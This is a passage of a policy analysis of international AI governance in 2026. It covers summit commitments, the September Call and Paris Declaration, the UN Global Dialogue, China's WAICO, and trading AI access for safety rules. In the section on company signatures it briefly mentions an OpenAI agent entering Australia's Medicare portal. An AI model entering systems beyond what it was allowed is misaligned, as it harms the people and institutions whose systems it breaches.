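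The Toronto method would work for the Seoul commitments, at least for the promise to publish a safety framework. It would hardly work for New Delhi, where governments took note of a playbook, because a researcher could not define what a government would have to do to score −1.

### Five conditions and the AI summits

Five conditions help to explain these results. The table compares the AI summits with the earlier cases.

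| Condition | Nuclear summits | Climate pledges | FATF | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable pledges | Many | Most large emitters | Yes | Few, mainly from companies in Seoul |
| Scheduled review | Voluntary reports until 2016 | Yes, in the treaty | Yes, by peers | No |
| Standing staff | None of their own | Yes | Yes | Only for the scientific report |
| Cost for outsiders | None | Very little | Reduced access to finance | None |
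| Leading state that stays | The United States, until 2016 | The EU; the United States left twice | The United States and the EU | None |

Three cases cannot prove that these conditions cause success, and these three are well known partly because they achieved something. Few people study forgotten voluntary agreements. Still, the pattern is plausible. The FATF meets all five conditions and has changed the most national laws. The nuclear summits had good pledges and a committed leader but no staff of their own, and much of their work faded when the leaders stopped meeting.

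Measurable pledges would be the easiest to add to the AI summits. Switzerland could ask each government to bring a "house gift" to Geneva, a pledge made separately from the joint declaration. Kenya might promise to publish a set of Swahili safety tests by the end of the year, and Britain might promise to help two other countries set up testing teams. Governments could make these pledges without negotiating the wording among 90 countries, and journalists could check the results.

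A review needs a date and someone to prepare it. Velasco and colleagues suggested a small permanent unit that would work with a team from each host, which would carry knowledge from one summit to the next without a large bureaucracy. This would cost little and would not require any state to give up authority. But the unit might have little influence if leaders lost interest, as happened to the officials in the nuclear contact group who were supposed to follow up on pledges.

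Penalizing countries that stay outside is much harder. Access to advanced chips could provide leverage, as access to dollars does for the FATF. Belfield has proposed an agreement under which only countries whose rules for frontier AI pass international checks could import the most advanced chips. But this would mostly put pressure on countries that buy chips, and little on the United States, whose companies design most of them. It might also push China to make more of its own.

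The United States is also the main obstacle to meeting the condition of having a leading state. The Paris Agreement survived two American withdrawals because the EU, China and others stayed, the secretariat kept working and the United States produces only around an eighth of the world's emissions. Its share of the world's AI computing power is far larger. An AI agreement could continue without American support, but it would leave out most of the important models.

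### Where the comparison with AI fails

Agreements in all of these fields took a long time to become stronger. The amended nuclear convention took effect almost eleven years after governments adopted it, and the Paris Agreement came six years after the Copenhagen Accord. The FATF's current round of reviews began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. AI models change a lot within a year, so a government that passed an AI review at the start of a six-year round would have been judged on models that nobody used by the end. An AI agreement would need reviews at least once a year, and probably whenever a developer released a much more capable model.

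Governments also had more direct control in the nuclear case. They owned or closely regulated the uranium, so a president could promise to send it abroad and then do so. The US government does not own OpenAI's models, and it would need a new law or the company's consent to keep a similar promise about them. The FATF is a better guide because it also depends on private companies. It reviews governments, which make the rules for their banks. California and New York have started to make rules for frontier developers.

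AI is easier to oversee in one respect, because fewer companies are involved. The FATF's standards apply to many thousands of banks in around 200 countries and territories, whereas Belfield estimated in 2024 that rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten companies. He also noted that each sensitive item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. If the United States and China agreed to reviews, a fairly small team could visit every important developer each year. Velasco and colleagues wanted the leading companies to join the core summit discussions as members or at least observers, which would make such visits easier to arrange.

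But AI has no equivalent of shipping the last uranium out of Ukraine. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can collect all the copies. A developer that keeps its weights private still has to protect them every day and test each new model. AI safety therefore depends mostly on the kind of continuous work that governments neglected after the nuclear summits ended.

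## Whether to include every country or start with a small group

Some group of governments has to organise the continuous oversight of frontier models, and its membership limits how much it can demand. Suppose five states are negotiating a text on frontier AI, and the strictest versions they would sign rate 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. A text that all five sign can be no stricter than 1. If the least willing state leaves, the other four can agree on 2, and the three most willing can agree on 4.

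How much it matters if two states stay out depends on whether they build frontier models. The table shows the strictness of each possible text multiplied by the share of frontier development it would cover. One column gives all five states equal shares, while the other gives 75 percent to the least willing state, 15 percent to the next least willing and splits the remaining 10 percent equally among the other three. These unequal shares roughly match the UN scientific panel's estimates of the computing power held by the United States, China and everyone else.

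| Who signs | Strictness | Strictness × share, equal shares | Strictness × share, concentrated shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five states | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The strictest four | 2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| The strictest three | 4 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| The strictest two | 7 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The strictest one | 9 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

A small group with strict rules does best when states have equal shares of the industry. If the industry is concentrated in a few states, a weak agreement that everyone signs does best, because the three strictest states would be imposing their demanding rules on only a tenth of the industry.

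This arithmetic is crude and probably overstates the value of the universal text, because it counts a strictness of 1 as worth something. If a text at that level only describes what developers already do, as the New Delhi Declaration largely does, signing it achieves nothing and even 0.4 is an improvement.

The strictness each country would accept may also depend on who else joins. The United States might accept a strictness of 3 if China did too, and China might do the same if the United States did. Leaving out either country would then make the other less willing, so a smaller group would not always agree to stricter rules.

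### Problems for a few countries and problems for all

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems by whose efforts determine the result. A single capable actor can solve some of them. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one country with a good space programme could deflect it and everyone else would be safe.

Success on other problems depends on the weakest country. The campaign to eradicate smallpox had to succeed everywhere, because the virus could spread again from any place it survived. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, decades after most rich countries had eliminated the disease. Problems such as climate change fall between these extremes, as the result depends on the sum of every country's efforts.

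Testing standards are most like the asteroid case, in which a few capable countries can act for everyone. If Britain's AI Security Institute writes a good test of hacking ability, Kenya can use it even if no other country helped to write it. The work requires only a few institutes with enough expertise and developers who give them access to models. No single government can ruin the standard by staying away, but more members still help, because results are easier to compare when many countries use the same test, and native speakers have to write the versions in other languages.

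The benefits of incident alerts are more additive. Each developer that reports makes others a little safer, and its warnings remain useful even if another company stays silent. But the developer involved in a particular incident is often indispensable because it has the only records of what its agent did. Any country could be a victim, so it makes sense to send warnings to all of them, including those with nothing to report.

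Capability thresholds are closer to smallpox eradication, which a single missing country could undo. If every developer but one holds back models that can break into a well-protected network, criminals will use that developer's model. So a threshold needs every country with a developer near it, which for now mainly means the United States and China. A threshold without one of them would still have some value. If the missing country's developers were six months behind, hospitals and banks would have six more months to repair their software.

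A halt to training depends most heavily on its least committed member, because a country that keeps training gains from everyone else's restraint. It would need the United States, China and any other country with enough advanced chips for a company to move its training there. Signatures from Finland or Barbados would add political support but would not slow any developer down.

### Three agreements of different sizes

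In 2026 governments tried three forms of membership within about four months. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance was open to every member state. The September Call was a coalition that any leader could join, and the November Paris Declaration brought governments and companies together in one text.

| | UN Global Dialogue | September Call | November Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 6–7 July 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
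| Countries at launch | 163 delegations, which signed nothing | 20, plus the European Commission | 6 |
| Companies at launch | Took part but signed nothing | None | 10 |
| Developing countries | Most of them | Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa, Türkiye | None at launch; Sierra Leone a day later |
| Testing | No agreed standard | Mandatory tests before release; independent evaluators with enough access | A common evaluation framework; outside evaluation "where appropriate" |
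| Incidents | No agreed rule | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Timely sharing of information, with no time limit |
| Thresholds | None | A possible international body would convene states when a model crosses one | None |
| Shutdown | No agreed rule | Not mentioned | Developers build ways to shut down models they control |
| Next step | "Common understandings" on priorities in 2027 | Explore creating an international institution | Explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

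#### The universal forum

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) made the Global Dialogue a place to discuss AI governance rather than negotiate rules. It meets once a year for up to two days and covers only non-military AI. Safe and trustworthy systems are one of its seven themes, and others include skills, human rights and open-source software. Two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, write a summary of each meeting, which does not bind the delegations because they do not sign it.

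The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the official attendance as 163 countries. Early press coverage mentioned people from more than 170 countries, a count that may include participants whose governments sent no delegation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations took part.

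The Geneva dialogue clearly reached many governments that other AI meetings had left out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never been part of any discussion on AI, allAfrica reported. This can't be literally true, because it would leave only 52 participants with any experience of such discussions, and at least 55 or so of the 90 countries that had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier must have been in Geneva. Guterres may have been counting only certain earlier initiatives.

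The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" reported by the co-chairs: AI's promise for development, the gaps in skills and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and the need for international cooperation. None of them mentions frontier models, model testing or incident reports. This is close to 0 on the scale from 0 to 10, though a first meeting with no power to negotiate could hardly have produced much more.

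Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, liked the wide consultation before the meeting, in which more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they pointed out that the UN lacks the authority to turn such talks into enforceable commitments, and they described the United States as "outside of or peripheral to" the dialogue. Wide participation therefore came with a weak result and did not win over the United States, the country that matters most to frontier AI.

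#### The open coalition

The September Call went much further. It asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission in the press report *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The official list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names, but two are the president and prime minister of Finland and one is the Commission's president, which leaves 20 countries. The figure of 21 probably counts Finland twice. The Call remains open to other leaders.

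South Africa signed the Call but did not endorse the New Delhi Declaration, which required far less. Kenya endorsed both. A strong text can therefore win support from developing countries, even from one that did not endorse a weaker text. The leaders behind the Call also promised not to widen the gap in access to AI and asked for trusted evaluation in every region, which may have helped attract these countries.

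Stanciuc named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries missing from the coalition at launch. The coalition therefore had little direct authority over frontier developers. Canada is home to Cohere, and the United Arab Emirates to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, but none of these is at the frontier. The European Commission has more influence because the AI Act applies to any company that sells models in Europe.

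The Call is also somewhat weaker than it appears, because its signatories asked others to act and did not promise to pass any law themselves. It lists mandatory testing among the actions for companies, although only a government can make testing mandatory.

#### Governments and companies together

Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted the meeting that produced the November Paris Declaration. Six governments signed it that day: France and five that had already backed the September Call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway).

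The number of signatories then changed quickly:

| Source | Governments or leaders | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian list, 9 November | 6 | 10 |
| Dutch list, 10 November | 9 | 9 |
| Macron's message to the Bridgetown summit, 23 November | 18 | 11 |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the statement as open to new endorsements, which explains part of the difference. It also names four civil society supporters, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' list added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. The omission could be a clerical error, or the company may have withdrawn. According to allAfrica, Macron counted 18 "Heads of State and government", which could include two leaders from the same country, as the September list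 did.

Even the wording differs slightly between official versions. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the version from the French president's office, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version leaves out "verification". Neither version creates a duty to verify, but the omission is unfortunate because checking each other's claims is the hardest part of any agreement on frontier AI.

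The companies that signed the Paris Call at launch included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, China and the US government were absent, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. The French Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power.

The Paris text is more detailed than the September Call but mostly softer. It replaced "mandatory" testing with support for outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The obvious explanation is that companies had not signed the September text but had to accept the Paris wording themselves. Two documents with different hosts can't prove this, but it fits the five-state example, in which the number of signatures matters less than whether the parties that must change their behaviour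 are willing to do so.

The companies made one fairly firm promise, which was to build ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. It excludes copies of models whose weights a company has already published, because the company does not control those copies. The promise also does not specify when a company must shut a model down.

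The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment is weaker than it sounds, because a developer has nothing to comply with in its home country if the authority there has not set or recognised a standard.

### A core group with a wider track

Velasco and colleagues proposed dividing the summit series into two tracks, one small and one large. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and political declarations would focus on it. The leading companies would join this track as members or observers. Track 2 would include many more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

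The memo suggests criteria for Track 1 membership that include a country's AI capabilities, its authority over leading developers, its experts and its regulations. It uses them to draw up a possible list of 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States.

A group of this size could negotiate in one room, and it includes every government needed for a capability threshold. Host countries could still use Track 2 to pursue their own interests without dropping unfinished work from earlier summits.

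But a small group that includes both the United States and China is not necessarily a strict one, because leaving out 70 countries does not help much if the group still needs the least willing government. By the time of the Dutch list, 11 of the 16 suggested members had backed the September Call, the November Paris Declaration or both. The other five, China, India, Italy, South Korea and the United States, had backed neither.

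Track 1 also excludes almost all developing countries. The only ones on the list are India and China, which is also a major supplier of AI. Africa and Latin America have no members. Kenya helped found the institute network but would belong to Track 2. Only Track 1 members could host summits or choose the hosts, so Kenya could do neither.

According to the memo, countries with fewer resources already have other global institutions for broader AI questions. This is reasonable when the subject is protecting a model's weights from theft, but less convincing when it is an incident that may happen in Nairobi. Countries could instead qualify for parts of Track 1 based on what they contribute. For example, Kenya could join the group on testing because it has people who can run tests, while talks about a halt to training could begin between the United States and China.

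### Whether company signatures can replace Washington's

Even without the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic can give British or Singaporean testers access to their models, publish results in a common format and warn a foreign ministry about a break-in. For testing standards and incident alerts, a company's cooperation may be more useful than its government's, because the company has the model and the records.

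The membership lists still have gaps. OpenAI signed the November Paris Declaration, but Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent entered in June, was not on the Dutch list of signatories. Google and Meta made no promise in Paris. The Seoul commitments also give reason for caution, because four leading developers have weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

The US government can also stop a company from keeping its promise. An order in June cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models. Another like it could shut out foreign evaluators just when a new model most needed testing, and Anthropic would have to follow American law rather than a voluntary declaration.

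A joint halt would be harder still for companies to organise by themselves. Competition authorities could treat an agreement between rivals to withhold products as a cartel. The companies also have no power to inspect Chinese data centres or to negotiate with Beijing, which promotes its own AI organisation. Company signatures can show that the industry would accept an agreement on thresholds or halts, but governments would have to make and verify it.

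### What market access could achieve

Speaking by video at Bridgetown, Macron suggested that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris text before they get access to markets. This would put pressure on Google and Meta without waiting for the US government, which refuses to give an international body a role in regulating AI.

The nine governments on the Dutch list represent roughly 340 million people, about the population of the United States, and some of their markets are rich. But France, Finland and the Netherlands could not easily impose the condition alone, because EU law sets the rules for selling general-purpose models in the single market. Macron would need support from the Commission and most other member states. Individual governments have more freedom over their own purchases, so a health ministry could refuse to buy from any developer that has not accepted the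 principles.

Whether the threat works depends on the cost of complying. Suppose an American company earns 25 percent of its revenue in the participating countries. If outside testing and incident reports cost it 2 percent of its worldwide revenue, it will probably comply. But if it had to hold back its best model everywhere for a year, and expected to lose 40 percent of its revenue to competitors as a result, it would do better to leave those markets. Countries can use access to their customers to get companies to take relatively cheap precautions, but they are unlikely to secure a halt this way.

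Europe already uses this kind of leverage through the AI Act. Most large American developers signed the accompanying code rather than leave, which is good evidence that a large market can influence companies whose own government is unwilling. But the Paris principles are currently too vague to be a condition of market access, because a regulator could not fairly exclude a company for failing to support evaluation "as appropriate".

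The conditions would also harm the countries that impose them. If a company left, local businesses would lose a useful model, and criminals elsewhere could still use it against them. The US government might respond with tariffs or limits on chip exports. It has already punished a former European commissioner over a law on online platforms, so retaliation is plausible.

Countries with no frontier developers become more valuable in this approach. Their signatures would add little to an agreement to halt training, but the potential loss of their customers would make a common condition more expensive to refuse. A coalition seeking market power would therefore have a practical reason to recruit developing countries, above all India, and to listen to them when writing the conditions.

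### Legitimacy and speed

The UN process is slow even when governments agree. In September 2024 they decided to start the Global Dialogue. They settled its terms of reference eleven months later and held the first meeting in July 2026. The co-chairs of the second meeting, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, are supposed to seek agreement on "common understandings". These will contribute to a wider review of UN digital policy, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the dialogue continues. By contrast, the leaders of the September Call and the Paris meeting produced two texts in seven weeks.

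A small group can write rules quickly, which matters when models change so much within a year. But other countries may refuse to adopt those rules, as India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An African government might ignore a safety test that works only in English, or suspect that a threshold exists to protect companies already above it.

An agreement can be legitimate without every country approving every sentence. The Financial Action Task Force started small, and most of the world now applies its standards. But developing countries had little say in those standards, which is a reason to admit some of them to an AI group earlier. An AI testing group could start with the existing institute network, publish its methods and let any country join once it has a team that can use them. The UN dialogue could then give the remaining countries a regular chance to question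 the results.

Thresholds need a different forum, because neither the institute network nor the Paris group includes China. One possibility is the G20, which includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, and is far smaller than the UN. Stanciuc reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. The G20 works by consensus, so the American government could still block a strict text, but it would have to do so in front of countries whose markets American companies want.

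## Whether access to AI can be exchanged for safety commitments

Countries with no frontier developers have markets and other assets that frontier states want, and most of them would like better access to AI. This makes issue linkage possible, where two negotiations are joined so that each side concedes on one and gains on the other. A developing country would adopt a safety rule it would otherwise not bother with, and a frontier state would provide compute, training or technology in return.

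The idea of exchanging access to AI for safety commitments is older than the summits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international body that could offer its members safe AI technology in return for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds that sharing AI resources may appeal to frontier states that want more of the world market. It also describes a harsher version, in which countries that meet the rules would restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't.

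### The arithmetic of a linked deal

Suppose a frontier state wants a developing country to regulate the data centres on its territory. Operators would have to check who rents large amounts of computing power, protect chips and model weights from theft, and report serious incidents. These rules would cost the developing country 2 units in inspectors' salaries and lost business. They would be worth 3 to the frontier state, because criminals would have one fewer place to work from. The frontier state could also provide compute and training, which would cost the frontier state 2 and be worth 3 to the developing country.

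| | Developing country | Frontier state |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule alone | −2 | +3 |
| Compute aid alone | +3 | −2 |
| Both together | +1 | +1 |

Neither government would act alone, because each would lose 2. If they link the rule and the aid, each gains 1.

The developing country also has to consider whether the aid will arrive. If the probability that it will is p, the country expects to gain 3p and lose 2, so it accepts only if p is above 2/3. This is a concern with American aid because in 2025 the Trump administration closed the US aid agency, USAID, after cancelling more than four fifths of its programmes.

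Suppose that a rival power offers help worth 0.5 and asks for no safety rule. If the developing country can take only one offer, 3p − 2 has to exceed 0.5, which raises the required probability from 2/3 to 5/6. If the rival's offer were worth 1 or more, even a completely reliable promise would not be enough.

A country that can accept both offers does not face this choice, but the rival's help may still reduce the value of the aid. If the rival has already trained some of the country's engineers, the aid might be worth only 2.5, and the required probability would be 4/5.

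The frontier state can also refuse. If it values the rule at only 1.5, it would give up 2 and be 0.5 worse off, so the deal fails however much the developing country wants it. A smaller package might work. With 70 percent of the aid, the frontier state would give up 1.4 and the developing country would receive 2.1, leaving each with a gain of 0.1. But if the frontier state values the rule at less than 4/3, no amount of aid satisfies both sides.

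The United States may well consider most such rules worth less than the access to AI it would give in exchange. The most capable models are in the United States and China, so a data centre rule in a country with few advanced chips does little to reduce danger. The same rule is worth more in a country that hosts large data centres for American companies.

Carrying out the deal in stages would reduce the risk of a broken promise. If the two governments divided it into four yearly parts, a developing country that received nothing in the first year would have lost 0.5 rather than 2, and could then stop enforcing the rule. This works for recurring costs such as salaries, but not for a concession that is hard to take back, such as a long mining lease.

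### What developing countries can offer

A developing country's market gives it some influence over companies, but India is one of the few with a market large enough to have much influence alone. Smaller countries would have to set a common condition for market access.

Sites for data centres are becoming more valuable because developers need land and electricity. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a $1 billion data centre in Kenya that would run on geothermal power. A host government can set conditions before it grants permits or connects a site to the grid. It loses much of this influence if the company can build in a neighbouring country instead, and most of it once the company has invested in a power plant in another country.

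Minerals give a country influence if buyers have few other suppliers. Congo and Rwanda mine much of the world's tantalum, a metal used in small capacitors for electronic devices. But both countries want jobs, investment and security from their minerals, and might not use that influence for AI safety.

Developing countries also have most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. China has reason to value those votes because it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The current American administration has rejected that role for the UN, so the votes matter much less to it.

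Shared testing is the offer most closely connected to safety. A Kenyan team that finds a model's faults in Swahili gives the developer information it would otherwise have to pay for and can use in every Swahili-speaking country. Kenya and the developer both gain from safer answers, so neither has to make a sacrifice. A small country can also offer testing without threatening to exclude anyone.

All five assets are better suited to obtaining modest precautions than to restraining frontier development. If the United States expects a more capable model to bring a large military advantage, it will not stop developing that model in exchange for tantalum and testers.

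The clearest exchange of access for commitments so far involved a rich country, the United Arab Emirates. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company under security assurances backed by both governments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements. This shows that the United States can trade access to chips for changes in behaviour. But the US government mainly wanted to keep the technology away from China, and the Emirates had money and energy that most developing countries lack.

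### The ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals. China and India still refused to join, because they expected many more of their citizens to buy refrigerators and the substitutes cost more.

In 1990 governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning expenses a country would not have without the treaty. For example, if a factory in India had to replace its machines to make refrigerators without the banned chemicals, the fund could pay for the conversion but not for expanding the factory. Developing and rich countries have seven seats each on the fund's executive committee, so the donors cannot decide alone.

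The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined, which both had done by 1992. Donors have since provided more than $4 billion, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. Countries have phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty covers.

The fund was only one reason the treaty worked. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, and companies developed affordable substitutes. There was also cheating. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery.

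The fund still comes closest to the worked example. Rich countries valued the rule highly because a thinner ozone layer would cause skin cancer among their citizens. The money was tied to particular factories, so recipients could see whether it had arrived. President George H. W. Bush's administration first opposed the fund, then accepted it on the understanding that it would set no precedent.

For AI, a similar fund could pay a country's extra costs for running safety tests or inspecting data centres. Those costs would be harder to calculate than the cost of converting a factory, and the results would be harder to confirm because unsafe AI, unlike factory emissions, can't be detected by measuring the air.

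### Peaceful nuclear technology

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, contains a broader exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that can help them develop it are supposed to do so. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to pursue disarmament negotiations.

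The treaty does not specify an amount for this help. The IAEA runs a technical cooperation fund that aims to raise roughly 90 million euros a year in voluntary contributions. The fund supports projects such as radiotherapy for cancer patients and the use of radiation to breed hardier crops.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and almost every country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American allies such as Germany and Japan had security guarantees, and many governments had no use for a bomb or could not afford one. These reasons probably mattered more than the treaty's promise of access to civilian nuclear technology.

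India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, have received some of the benefits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it. Pakistan takes part in the IAEA's technical cooperation, and in 2008 nuclear suppliers exempted India from a rule that had blocked most of its civilian nuclear trade. This weakens the treaty's bargain, because a country has less reason to accept rules if it can get the reward without them. Many members also complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament. An AI deal would invite the same complaint if it made Kenya inspect its data centres but left American developers free to ignore their own danger thresholds.

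### The $100 billion climate promise

At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries set a goal of providing developing countries with $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. They linked the money to "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency" but never specified how much each developing country would receive for what emissions cuts. They also didn't agree on how much each donor would contribute, so no single donor was clearly responsible for a shortfall.

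The OECD put the total at $83 billion in 2020 and about $116 billion in 2022, the first year it passed $100 billion. Much of this was loans. Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity, adjusted for the cost of repaying them and for projects that had little to do with climate, and estimated the true value for 2022 at no more than $35 billion.

The difference changes whether the developing country should accept the deal in the worked example. If 83 percent of the promised aid arrives, the country receives 2.5 for a rule that costs it 2, and it should still accept. If only 35 percent arrives, it receives about 1 and should refuse. Two governments reading the same accounts can therefore disagree about whether a promise was worth accepting.

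Many developing countries did submit climate pledges, often promising to carry out one part regardless and the rest only if they received foreign money. But donors' late payment damaged trust. When governments agreed in 2024 on a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, an Indian negotiator called it an "optical illusion".

An AI agreement should state who pays, what counts as payment and what the recipient does in return. The ozone negotiators settled most of this before China and India joined, while the climate negotiators left much of it open.

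### What is on offer now

Present offers of access to AI involve little dedicated money, and none requires a developing country to make a commitment about frontier AI.

| Offer | Money committed | Conditions for recipients |
|---|---|---|
| UN's proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | None yet; target of $3 billion | No commitment on frontier AI |
| New Delhi access charter | No sum in the declaration | None; it is voluntary |
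| American AI exports programme | Loans and guarantees for individual projects; no fixed total | American export controls and rules on who may use the technology |
| EU's Global Gateway | Up to €300 billion sought by 2027 for infrastructure of all kinds | EU principles on transparency, the environment and security |
| China's pledges and its new AI organisation | No sum; 5,000 training places over five years | No commitment on frontier AI |

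#### The Global Fund and the access charter

In 2024 UN members asked Secretary-General António Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity building, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. His report places countries in five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop AI. According to Digital Watch's summary, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, a fund of $1–3 billion could help some countries move from the bottom tier to the next in two to four years. Each would gain a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, adopt a national AI strategy and take part in international collaboration.

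Guterres used the higher figure, $3 billion, in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026. He called it less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the text published by the United Nations. That is true only of the very largest companies, but the sum is small by the industry's standards. If the fund divided it equally among 60 countries, each would receive $50 million. At $50,000 for a chip and its share of the server, that would buy 1,000 chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff.

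In July, Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. He also said more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a separate UN-supported capacity-building network. The fund was still a proposal at the Bridgetown summit in November, allAfrica reported. The network could provide training before the fund exists, but it cannot replace the money for chips.

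The New Delhi offer, the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, has even less backing. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs describes it as a framework to promote access to "foundational AI resources", support local innovation and strengthen "resilient AI ecosystems". Governments only took note of the charter, and the declaration does not say who would provide the resources. Ethiopia, for example, would have no donor to ask for compute, and it owes nothing in return. The charter is therefore a statement of purpose, not an exchange of access for safety commitments.

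#### American and European offers

President Trump ordered the American exports programme set up in July 2025. Under it, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government can support these packages with loans, guarantees and other financing, so a buyer may get better terms than it could arrange alone. This support is closer to purchase financing than to aid, so a country too poor to repay a loan may get little from it.

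Packages must comply with American export controls, which can require a buyer to keep chips from prohibited users. This security commitment could also keep powerful hardware away from criminals, but it does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. Washington has also considered asking for loyalty. A draft letter to signatories of its June 2026 statement on AI opportunity told them to stay out of China's rival framework.

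The EU's Global Gateway has by far the largest headline figure, but that figure is a target for public and private investment across transport, energy, health, education and digital projects, with no fixed amount reserved for AI. Its emphasis on trusted suppliers and data protection could improve the security of an African data centre. The EU could go further and pay for local testing teams in countries that agree to share their results with its AI Office. This would cost little, and the EU could use the results to enforce the AI Act.

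#### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main offer comes through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan.

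By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a ministry spokesman (Yicai, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first member to do so. The organisation therefore has a stronger legal basis than the AI summits, though it is still getting started.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's first priority is to build capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It is also supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's role in governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among the organisation's functions. Safe and trustworthy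 AI is one of its aims, so members could eventually use the organisation to agree on common tests.

For now, China is telling prospective members that membership requires few concessions. Xinhua reported in July that joining would not affect cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development. China's offer corresponds to the rival offer without a safety rule in the worked example. It need not prevent a linked deal, because a country can accept it alongside Western aid. If the United States demanded that countries choose one side, the two offers would compete directly, and countries would want more in return for accepting any safety rule that Washington also wanted.

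The specific promises are modest so far. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. If the training places went only to WAICO's 38 founding members, each would get about 26 a year. The weather system may be the most useful offer, because a government could use it to warn people about floods without first building an AI industry.

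Fortune (2026) said the organisation was widely seen as a response to the United States. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called it a way to push developing countries towards Chinese chips, models and software. She thinks the offer could attract governments that cannot afford American frontier models and distrust institutions they did not help to build. But China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that this one is different.

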